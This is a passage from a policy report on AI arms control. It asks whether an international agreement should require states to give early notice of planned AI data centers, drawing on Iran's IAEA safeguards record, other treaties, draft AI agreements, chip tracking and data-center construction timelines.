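On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for reasons that had little to do with Code 3.1. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Eslami said the plant was already built and would start once workers had installed the centrifuges. The IAEA asked for immediate access to the plant and its design documents, and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the IAEA canceled the visit.

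If Eslami's description was accurate, the notice was late under the modified rule by at least the time it took to build the plant. Under the original rule, it was on time only if Iran planned to bring no nuclear material into the plant before 9 December 2025, 180 days after the notice. Nobody outside Iran knows when it planned to do so, and the IAEA cannot tell whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

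In February 2026 the IAEA twice asked Iran to arrange the postponed checks of the enrichment plant. Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks", but the IAEA could not confirm that it had been attacked. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where the IAEA thinks Iran also keeps much of its most highly enriched uranium.

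If Iran had declared the plant when it decided to build it, inspectors would probably have known its location and layout before the war. They might also have seen the halls while the halls were empty. Iran instead gave one day of notice, which was only enough time to arrange a visit.

### War and refused access

The attacks of June 2025 lasted twelve days, and the United States joined them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, but in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The agency carried out 11 inspections between late August and early November, all at undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution calling for fuller cooperation, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February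 2026, and the IAEA stopped its work in Iran a second time. It has since inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

Iran says that normal monitoring cannot proceed under threat of attack. In a February 2026 letter, it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" in these conditions. In November it cited repeated US threats against its nuclear facilities and a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its program, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also argued that inspection findings would reach the United States, a member of the Board, and could guide further strikes. Iran's envoy said that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran still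 says that it will resume full safeguards when legal and practical conditions allow.

The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unusual situation that both sides must work through, but it says Iran may not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Western governments add that there is no technical obstacle to inspectors visiting the bombed sites.

Iran's argument has some force for the attacked sites, where a visit could reveal what survived. It also has some force for the Isfahan plant, because Iran wants to keep the plant's location from an attacker, and the design documents could reveal it even if the IAEA read them in Tehran, as it offered to do. The argument does less to explain why Iran refused access to the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Iran opened several of them in autumn 2025, when it already faced the threat of further attack, and closed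 most of them again after the Board's resolution. This suggests that the refusals were at least partly political pressure.

Of the gaps in the IAEA's knowledge, only some come from late notice.

| Gap | Main cause | Would notice at the decision to build have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow unknown to the IAEA until September 2009 | Late notice | Yes |
| No early designs for the reactors announced in 2023 | Refusal to apply the modified rule | Yes |
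| No visit to the Isfahan plant on 13 June 2025 | Bombing | Probably, because inspectors could have visited earlier |
| No visit or design documents for that plant since | Refused access during a war | Partly, because the IAEA would already have known the location and planned layout |
| No count of Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025 | Bombing, then refused reports and access | No |
| No monitoring of centrifuge workshops since February 2021 | End of monitoring under the nuclear deal | No, because the rule does not cover such workshops |

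The most dangerous gap in inspectors' knowledge is the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA measure. Inspectors knew about this uranium because Iran had declared it and they had measured it. An earlier deadline for declaring new buildings would not show where the uranium is now.

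### What the Board decided in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the Board found Iran non-compliant over uranium traces at several undeclared locations, which Iran had failed to explain since 2019. The finding did not prove that Iran had a secret weapons program. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance, and that outsiders can easily mistake such a finding for proof. The Board put off reporting the finding to the Security Council for more than a year, hoping Iran would cooperate.

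On 10 June 2026 the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board demanded full information on Iran's nuclear material, design information for its facilities, and access to check both. It stressed that Iran cannot amend or suspend the safeguards agreement on its own and is legally obliged to apply modified Code 3.1. The Board did not yet refer the case to the UN Security Council.

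On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to instruct the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors described the resolution's purpose as narrow. Patience had not improved Iran's cooperation, they said, and they wanted the Board to perform the reporting duty it had deferred. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto any measure. Grossi addressed the Council in October and urged Iran to grant access immediately.

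Iran faced more criticism at the November meeting. In a joint statement on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The article reports no new resolution.

### The effects of the rule and the cost of refusing it

When Iran chose to apply modified Code 3.1, the IAEA learned of projects early. Iran's 2003 notice about the Arak reactor is the best example. But foreign intelligence agencies found Fordow, not the IAEA through a notice under the rule, and the rule did not stop Iran from finishing the plant.

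The modified rule changed the legal argument about Fordow. The original rule would have permitted Iran's silence about the plant, as it had permitted Iraq's about its unfinished sites. Under the modified rule, the Board could call that silence a failure to meet Iran's obligations without showing what the plant was for. Supporters of advance notice for data centers expect the same benefit. In Iran's case, the benefit was smaller in practice because Iran had announced two and a half years earlier that it no longer accepted the modified rule.

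Iran faced few consequences that can be traced to its refusal of the rule alone. The sanctions of 2010 came mainly from its refusal to stop enrichment. After Iran stopped applying the rule for the second time, the IAEA sent reminders and the Board passed critical resolutions, but neither attached a penalty to the missing design information. The referral of September 2026 is based on the unexplained uranium traces. Iran did lose credibility, because it cannot easily show that a new plant is peaceful when inspectors have never seen its design. Other governments also lost information they would have wanted before deciding whether to negotiate or use force.

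The responses were also slow. Iran first refused to apply the rule in March 2007, the Security Council ordered it to do so more than three years later, and Iran complied only in 2016, in return for sanctions relief. If a state refused to declare a large AI data center and the other parties moved at this pace, the site would be running before they agreed on a response.

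## What other treaties, AI treaty drafts and national laws require in advance

Nuclear safeguards require notice of a facility before it operates, and the Euratom Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Espoo Convention on environmental assessment contain similar duties. Proposals for AI agreements would make states report their chips in great detail, but they contain little about data centers that do not exist yet.

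### Nuclear investments in the European Union

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a common market for nuclear materials and equipment in western Europe and still applies to every member state of the European Union. Article 41 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires companies in certain nuclear industries to report their investment projects to the European Commission. The duty covers new installations, replacements and conversions that meet criteria the Council of the European Union sets for type and size.

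Article 42 (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires a company to notify the Commission at least three months before it signs its first contracts with suppliers or, if it does the work itself, before work begins. The member state concerned receives the same notice for information. The Commission then discusses the project with the company and gives the member state its views. When the Commission opens a detailed examination, EU rules recommend that the company wait for the result, but do not forbid it to go ahead.

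The duty is still in use. World Nuclear News' *PEJ seeks European Commission approval for nuclear project* reports that Polskie Elektrownie Jądrowe, the company developing Poland's first nuclear power plant, has notified the Commission of the project and needs the Commission's opinion for later steps.

Several features of the Euratom rule would suit data centers. It applies directly to companies, which build most data centers. It is tied to a signed contract, which is easier to date than a decision because the supplier has a copy. It also covers conversions, so a company could not avoid it by putting new equipment in an old building. But the Commission uses these notices to assess investments, and a company planning a commercial power plant has little reason to hide it. The rule's history therefore gives little evidence of how well a contract trigger would work against a government that wanted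 to cheat.

### Facilities for the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows states to make small amounts of the chemicals on its strictest list, Schedule 1, for research, medicine and protection against attack. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and it must make most of them in a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold at most 100 liters each.

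The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least 180 days before a new Schedule 1 facility begins operating, the state must send the OPCW's Technical Secretariat the exact location, a detailed technical description, an equipment list and diagrams. The state must also give at least 180 days' notice of any planned change to what it has declared. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) adds that the state and the organization must conclude a facility agreement before operations start.

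The convention does not require notice of the decision to build such a facility. The original Code 3.1 had the same gap, but it matters less here because a plant with a few hundred liters of reaction vessels takes much less time and money to build than a reactor.

In another part of the convention, a decision does trigger a deadline. A state that wanted to convert an old weapons factory to peaceful production had to submit a request within 30 days of deciding to do so, and no later than four years after the convention entered into force, unless the factory was already in permitted use. The member states then had to approve the request, and the detailed plans were due 180 days before work began. The four-year limit prevented states from postponing the request indefinitely by claiming that they had not yet decided. Modified Code 3.1 has no equivalent limit for its first notice.

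The convention requires less notice for less dangerous chemicals. A state declares its expected production of Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large commercial uses, 60 days before each year starts, and reports any additional plans five days before the activity begins. An AI agreement could similarly require the earliest notice only for the largest sites.

Governments need time to collect this information from companies. A US federal rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *New Schedule 1 production facility*, requires a company to send its declaration to the Commerce Department at least 200 days before it starts production. That leaves the government 20 days to pass the information on.

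In November 2019 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention added several chemicals to Schedule 1, effective 7 June 2020. Some existing facilities then had to be declared, but the convention set no deadline for this. The OPCW secretariat derived one from the next annual declaration, due on 2 October 2020, and did not require facilities to stop work in the meantime. An AI agreement would probably face this problem more often. As training methods improve, its parties may have to lower the size above which data centers must be declared, and each change would bring in sites that are already running or under construction. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for declaring such sites from the start.

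### Projects that could harm a neighboring country

The Espoo Convention of 1991, administered by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires states to warn their neighbors about projects that could damage the neighbors' environment. Under UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), the duty applies to projects that need official approval, appear on a list of activities such as oil refineries and large power stations, and are likely to cause significant harm across a border.

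The host state must notify each affected state directly, "as early as possible and no later than when informing its own public". There is no fixed number of days. According to a UNECE guide, the timing in practice depends on when the authorities themselves learn of a project. An affected state that wants to take part receives the environmental assessment and can comment and consult before the host state makes its final decision. The host state must take due account of the comments but may still approve the project.

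If a state thinks a project will affect it but has received no notice, it can demand information. If the two states disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission. Code 3.1 has no comparable procedure for a state that suspects its neighbor of failing to report a plant.

The existing convention could not serve as an AI agreement. Its list of covered activities does not include data centers, although it could cover a large gas-fired power station built for one. The convention excludes exclusively global impacts, which rules out most of the dangers an AI agreement would address. It also lets states protect information for reasons of national security or commercial secrecy. Neither the United States nor China is a party.

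Other states can easily check a deadline tied to a public announcement by comparing the day a notice arrived with the day the government published its plans. But a government that builds in secret never informs its public, so it never reaches the deadline. It then has only the vague duty to notify "as early as possible", and the affected state would have to find the site first.

Of these rules, the Chemical Weapons Convention is closest in purpose to an AI agreement, because it aims to stop a dangerous use of facilities that also have peaceful uses. But it requires notice of new facilities only before they begin operating. Only the Euratom and Espoo rules regularly require notice before construction, and neither was designed to catch cheating. Modified Code 3.1 is therefore unusual in having both an early deadline and the purpose of preventing weapons, so evidence from other treaties cannot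 easily supplement its record.

### What a full draft AI agreement requires

The 15-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI systems much smarter than humans. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and restrict some research. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A technical body would coordinate compliance checks, and either of the two countries could veto its decisions.

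The draft's reporting duties center on "covered chip clusters", defined as any set of AI chips in one place or linked by a fast network with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| What a state must report | When |
|---|---|
| A register of all its covered chip clusters | Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force |
| An updated register | At least every 90 days |
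| A planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international | At least 14 days before the transfer, which needs the technical body's approval |
| A training run above 10^22 operations | Before it starts, with approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Withdrawal from the agreement | 12 months in advance |

The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. No article requires a state to report a building that it or a company plans to build. The draft's definition of "AI hardware" includes power supplies and cooling equipment, which builders install before the chips, but the draft does not require the register to list either.

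A company in a member state can buy land for a new AI data center, build the halls and connect the power without its government having to report it to the coalition. When the first shipment of chips is ready, the government must give 14 days' notice, and the technical body must approve the transfer, as it normally does for sales and transfers among member states. The government must also have declared the facility by the time it holds more than 16 H100-equivalents. So the formal warning before chips arrive could be as short as two weeks. Other governments would probably learn about a very large site sooner through their intelligence services, but they would have no agreed description of it.

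Other parts of the draft would be easier to apply with earlier notice. Member states must make their facilities accessible to inspectors, for example by ensuring that a team can reach each one within 12 hours from an international airport. They must also avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers and must not spread chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. If a new site breaks one of these rules, inspectors may find out only after the owner has paid for it. Scher and colleagues approve of the IAEA's published guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easier to inspect, but their draft does not give its technical body a chance to comment on designs.

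The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the historical precedents they cite, went further than the draft. It listed the main naval powers' large warships and required each government to tell the others when it replaced one. The government had to report the date it authorized the new ship, the date the builders laid the keel, and the ship's main dimensions. This requirement is similar to modified Code 3.1, which the IAEA's Board adopted 70 years later. The treaty also shows that rival military powers have been willing to accept such a duty.

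The appendices come somewhat closer to advance notice. One describes a possible path to the full agreement in which the United States and China would first exchange confidential information every year on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. This exchange would cover the data centers of existing systems. The two countries would also notify each other before major training runs. Scher and colleagues present this path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

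The omission makes more sense given the draft's aims. The draft would let the coalition's leaders cap the yearly production of AI chips at a level that allows only the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion". Few companies would build huge data centers under such a cap. An agreement that let the industry keep growing, while monitoring what the chips do, would cover many more construction projects, and there would be more reason to require early notice of them.

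A duty to declare planned sites would be procedurally easy to add to the draft. The two leading states can amend it by consensus, without waiting for each of the other members to accept the change, whereas states accepted modified Code 3.1 one by one.

### What other AI proposals have in common

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, and sorted their policies into 34 categories. Four of the proposals would limit computing power, while the others focus on checking compliance. The following categories are the most relevant to declarations.

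| Policy | Proposals that include it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Reports on how computing power is used | 5 |
| Official approval before a training run | 4 |
| Moving chips into monitored facilities | 1 |

None of the 34 categories is a duty to declare planned data centers. This is reasonably good evidence that the idea plays a small part in current proposals, but it doesn't prove that nobody has suggested it, because the categories are broad and one of the eight sources lists up to a hundred separate policies. For example, Baker and colleagues, whose work is among the eight, suggest visits during construction. Such visits would require early knowledge of a site, but they have no category of their own.

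The proposals focus on what already exists, such as chips and training runs. A registry of chip locations shows where chips are now. If states also had to register the intended location of chips they had ordered, it would give some advance notice, perhaps months before delivery. But it would still miss sites that companies had chosen but not yet ordered chips for.

Early notice would fit particularly well with two of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. They would cap computing speed at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so these limits correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. A site planned for 300,000 chips would exceed both limits, and a declaration when the builder plans the power supply would reveal this before the money was spent.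 Both proposals would also require licenses above lower limits. A license could serve as advance notice if the owner had to obtain it before construction and the national regulator shared the application with other states.

### National laws and the Paris Call

The United States came close to requiring early reports on large computing clusters. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit precision. The reports had to include each cluster's location and total computing power.

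In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter if they had acquired or developed such a cluster, or planned to do so within the next six months. The rule would have covered some data centers that were not yet running. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

Even if the rule had survived, it would have informed only the US government. The United States could have used the information to meet a duty under an international agreement, much as it does with declarations from chemical companies. But six months is short notice for a large site that takes more than a year to build. The builders would usually have done much of the construction by then.

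A 2023 European Union directive on energy efficiency requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on matters such as floor area, energy and water use, and waste heat. Sites used exclusively for defense or civil protection are exempt. A site with about 400 to 500 H100 chips would meet the 500-kilowatt threshold. But the reports do not separate AI chips from other servers, and most of the required figures describe the previous year's operation, so the owner of a planned site would have nothing to report.

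The same directive requires an assessment of whether a planned data center above one megawatt could reuse its waste heat. National authorities may therefore learn of a project early from these assessments, but the directive does not create a central list of planned sites from them.

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires advance notice of some AI models, though not of data centers. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will use more than 10^25 operations in training. Lawmakers reasoned that companies reserve computing power well in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to data centers, whose owners have to arrange land and power long before they install chips.

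International declarations have been less specific. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Neither promise requires a state to declare its planned or running data centers.

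### Whether chip tracking makes early notice unnecessary

The best argument against a duty to declare planned data centers is that tracking chips could make it unnecessary. A data center cannot train an AI model without chips, so if inspectors followed every AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility, a state would have none to install in undeclared buildings. Relying on chip tracking would also spare companies from reporting projects that may never go ahead.

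Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which supports the argument for tracking chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at these companies as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect tracking to keep working as dangerous systems come to need fewer chips. A duty to declare buildings would then become less useful, because about 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-meter container and need hardly any construction.

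Tracking new chips does not account for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to one million H100 chips into China. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

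If a million missing chips were each equivalent to an H100, they would need about 1,000 to 1,300 megawatts, roughly the power of the largest known AI data center. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a state would need only a small part of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in little more than a day.

A state that had gathered thousands of untracked chips could run them in an undeclared new building, which would itself be a breach, or in an old factory or an ordinary data center. The draft suggests inspecting all aluminum smelters, whose power use is comparable to that of AI data centers, to check that nobody has converted them. A notice duty would therefore have to cover conversions, as the Euratom Treaty does. The problem should shrink with time, since AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years.

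Domestic chip production is a weaker objection at present. China's chip supply chain is growing, and a government that controls a chip factory could try to hide part of its output, for example by recording working chips as defective. To limit this, the draft requires states to count broken chips as working until inspectors confirm they were destroyed, and it halts production at any factory where tracking is not feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories cannot yet make leading AI chips. Such factories may become possible if less advanced chips are enough to break the agreement, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

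Nobody operates a complete chip-tracking system today. To build one, states would have to agree on access to factories, train inspectors and decide which chips to cover. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop remote monitoring methods that can withstand a government's secret attempts to defeat them. Declarations of planned sites need no new technology, so states could begin making them before the tracking system is complete.

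Even with perfect tracking, notice at the planning stage could give other governments a year or more to respond, instead of the draft's 14 days. The extra time has some value if a dispute can still change the project, but much less if the agreement permits large data centers and everyone already knows the site from news reports.

A state that withdrew from the agreement would not need to move its monitored chips into empty halls built beforehand. The chips would already be in working data centers, and the state could expel the inspectors and use them there. New halls would help it more if they were underground or otherwise protected. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in known places partly so that other states can disable them if a government breaks the agreement. An undeclared, fortified building could weaken that threat even before any chips went missing.

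If states had to choose between chip tracking and early notice, chip tracking would be better, because it follows the equipment that makes a data center dangerous and can cover much smaller sites. Early notice is most useful as a supplement during the first years of an agreement, when tracking is incomplete and many old chips are still in use. It would also be more useful in an agreement that allows large new data centers than in one that nearly stops their construction.

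## When the duty would begin and which projects it would cover

A duty to declare planned data centers needs an event that triggers it and a minimum project size. Under Modified Code 3.1, the trigger is the decision to build or to authorize building. In a data center project, several events could count as that decision, and they may be more than a year apart.

### The steps of a project

A project can begin with someone who will never run a data center. According to Wicks, a land broker may look for sites with enough power, take an option to buy a promising one later, and then offer it to data center companies. Mastt's *Data Center Development*, a vendor's guide for builders, includes a table of the typical order of steps, in which the request to the power utility comes before the land purchase and funding comes after both.

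| Step | Who knows about it | What proves it happened | What can still stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site search | Developer or broker | Internal studies | A better site elsewhere |
| Land option | Developer and landowner | Option contract | The developer lets the option lapse |
| Grid request | Developer and utility | Dated application | Lack of power, or no serious plan to build |
| Permits | Local officials, often the public | Dated applications and approvals | Refusal, lawsuits, local opposition |
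| Financing | Owner, lenders, sometimes a tenant | Loan or lease contract | A lender or tenant withdraws |
| Groundbreaking | Anyone with satellite images | Cleared land | Shortages, or a change of strategy |
| Chip order | Buyer and chip company | Purchase contract | The buyer sends the chips elsewhere |
| Power connection | Owner and utility | Utility records, a finished substation | Late equipment |
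| Chip installation | Owner, suppliers, workers | Delivery records, serial numbers | Very little |

The order of funding and construction varies between projects. xAI started building Colossus 2 in Memphis before it had secured all the funding, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*.

Published figures on failure cover only some of these steps. Many announced projects do not open on time. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on weekly satellite monitoring, reports that nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 gigawatts had announced opening dates in 2026, but that about 200 projects totaling 10 gigawatts were likely to open that year. In March, the data company Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 gigawatts due that year. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and about 11 had passed no milestone beyond the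 announcement.

These figures mostly measure delays, and a delayed project may still open. The research firm SemiAnalysis also objects that Sightline Climate probably tracks large, publicly announced projects, many by inexperienced developers, and that almost none of the doubtful capacity has reached construction. If that is right, it is a reason to start the duty to give notice some time after a project is announced.

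Local opposition stops some projects at the permit stage. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) counts more than 140 local groups in the United States that have blocked or delayed over $60 billion of investment. At Epoch AI's cost estimates, that sum would pay for about 1.6 gigawatts of data centers with their servers, or 5 gigawatts without them. Both figures are small shares of the 190 gigawatts that companies have announced since 2024, according to Sightline Climate.

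After groundbreaking, the main risk is delay. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes an estimate, based on SynMax's images, that major projects due in 2026 would miss their deadlines by more than three months. Companies also sometimes stop a phase after construction begins, as Microsoft did in Wisconsin.

### Which step counts as the decision to build

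The duty should not begin when a developer takes a land option or files a grid connection request, because both steps come too early. Both are cheap compared with a data center, and a developer can hold several while intending to build only one. Many grid connection requests never lead to a building. If either step triggered the duty, the body that checks the agreement would receive a long list of sites without knowing which ones would be built.

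A chip order is too late to start the duty to give notice, because the building may be mostly finished by then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips on a large scale takes about half a year, while building a data center takes one to two years, or two to three for a very large one.

Financing would be a better starting point for the duty, but its date is hard to determine. A rich company can pay from its own cash, and construction can start while the owner is still raising money, as happened with Colossus 2.

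The closest match to the nuclear rule's decision to construct is the first binding contract to build at a named site, or to supply major equipment for it, such as transformers or turbines. The owner loses money if it backs out, and the date is easy to establish, as with supplier contracts under the Euratom Treaty. The equivalent of the rule's "authorize" half is the day an authority permits the main construction work.

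Both events would miss some projects. A company can buy turbines in bulk and assign them to a site later, or have its own staff begin the work without a contract. A government that builds a data center for its military may not need a permit. The rule therefore also needs an event that outsiders can see, and the start of land clearing is the best one. A workable rule would start the duty at the earliest of the three events and require the first notice within 14 days.

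This rule would sometimes give less warning than the literal wording of modified Code 3.1, because a board may decide to build months before anyone signs a contract. But inspectors could check when the duty began. Iran's case shows that an earlier date is of little use if outsiders can't establish it.

### How long construction takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a data center to reach a total power capacity of one gigawatt, measured from the first visible land clearing or the first permit evidence of work. Epoch AI's database then contained 13 large US sites. The end dates were forecasts, because Epoch AI expected the first of these sites to reach one gigawatt in January 2026.

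More recent records allow a check on three of those sites. The power figures are for computing equipment.

| Site | Land clearing began | First buildings running | Latest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |

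The dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Colossus 2*. Several are estimates. When nobody announces an opening, Epoch AI assumes a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

Construction of Colossus 2 was unusually fast, partly because xAI built next to an existing building and put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. xAI had projected that the site would reach one gigawatt in 12 months, but Epoch AI's records suggest it took 13 to 16.

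Smaller sites do not take much less time to build than large ones. Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction* gives about 18 months from groundbreaking to power for a typical 50-megawatt facility. SynMax tracked 138 US projects due in 2025 and found that large campuses often finished as fast as smaller ones, or faster. The median build time was about five months shorter than in SynMax's older data. If build times keep falling, a duty that gives ample warning today could give much less in a few years.

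### How much notice each rule would give

The table compares four rules for a hypothetical site with 300 megawatts of computing equipment, where the first chips arrive 24 months after the first binding contract. At Epoch AI's prices, the site costs $11.4 billion, with $3.6 billion for land, buildings and utilities and $7.8 billion for servers and network equipment. In this simplified example, the owner spends the $3.6 billion evenly over the construction period. The table then repeats the calculation for a 12-month build.

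| Rule | Notice, 24-month build | Construction money spent by then | Notice, 12-month build | Construction money spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | About 24 months | Almost none | About 12 months | Almost none |
| 180 days before chips arrive | 6 months | $2.7 billion | 6 months | $1.8 billion |
| 14 days before a chip transfer | 2 weeks | $3.5 billion | 2 weeks | $3.5 billion |
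| Register updated every 90 days | None, and up to 90 days late | $3.6 billion | None, and up to 90 days late | $3.6 billion |

Under every rule, installing and testing the chips adds some time between notice and first use. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025 and the first building was fully running in late September, so notice given 14 days before the transfer would have come about three and a half months before first use.

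The 180-day rule works better than its place in the table suggests. Buying chips takes about half a year, so six months before they arrive, the owner may be just about to commit the $7.8 billion. An objection then could still save most of the project's cost.

Requiring notice 180 days before first use would give inspectors less chance to see a data center under construction than requiring it at the decision to build. If a building starts running about 150 days after its roof is complete, inspectors would get the 180-day notice only about a month before the roof is complete. If notice were due at the decision to build, they could see the foundations, the cable routes and the empty halls.

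On a 12-month build, a decision-to-build rule gives 6 months more notice than a 180-day rule, instead of 18, and on very fast projects the 180-day rule gives more. xAI opened its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, after 122 days by converting a closed Electrolux factory. CRE Daily describes it as a 300-megawatt facility, but the leading data centers of mid-2024 had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the site probably had about half that capacity when it opened. A decision-to-build rule would have given at most four months' notice, while a 180-day rule would have given six because xAI would have had to wait another 58 days.

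The two rules therefore work best together, with notice due at the decision to build or 180 days before the first chips arrive, whichever is earlier. Projects that take less than six months would have to wait until 180 days after giving notice to receive their first chips. That delay would set back a company racing its competitors, and some governments would refuse the requirement for that reason.

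### A size limit in megawatts

Owners often cannot state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents when they decide to build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes six US sites, most of which their builders expect to finish in late 2028. It had to estimate the sites' computing capacity from the trend in chip efficiency, and suggests they will probably use Nvidia's Blackwell chips and later the successor generation, Rubin.

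A site's computing capacity is uncertain even when the site has chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* describes one site that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI changed its view of the mix of chips there and cut the site's projected capacity from 222,000 to 151,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate only moved from 457 to 453 megawatts.

Power is easier to state in advance than computing capacity, but converting a limit on computing into megawatts is difficult. States would have to multiply the computing capacity they care about by the lowest power per unit of capacity they expect when the site opens, which may be years after the notice.

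An agreement might be meant to cover sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents. At Abilene's efficiency, a site of that size needs 81 megawatts of computing equipment. The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, is due to have 1,400 megawatts and, by Epoch AI's projection, 4.2 million H100-equivalents. At that efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents need only 33 megawatts. If states set the limit at 80 megawatts based on today's chips, a site opening in 2028 could reach about 240,000 H100-equivalents without any notice.

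A limit of about 30 megawatts would suit this agreement, though the parties would have to lower it as chips improve. It would cover many sites with little AI computing power. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei in China has 169 megawatts but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia. It uses Nvidia's H20 chip, which is much slower than the H100. A 30-megawatt site with those chips would have fewer than 6,000 H100-equivalents. The limit would also include ordinary data centers without AI chips, whose owners would have to declare the site's purpose and accept an occasional visit.

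The number of notices would be manageable. According to Sightline Climate, companies announced 777 data centers above 50 megawatts between 2024 and early 2026, or about one a day. A 30-megawatt threshold would cover more projects, but the contract trigger would exclude those that never get beyond an announcement.

Much lower limits would not work for planned sites. If the level of concern were 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same calculation would give a limit of about 3 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only above about 10 megawatts, so outsiders could rarely tell whether a state had failed to declare such a site. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues corresponds to about 20 kilowatts. A company can reach that by putting two or three servers in a room, with no construction project to declare.

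The limit should apply to all the power planned for computing equipment, from any source. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn natural gas on site to avoid long waits for a grid connection, so a limit based on grid requests alone would miss much of their capacity.

### Campuses built in phases

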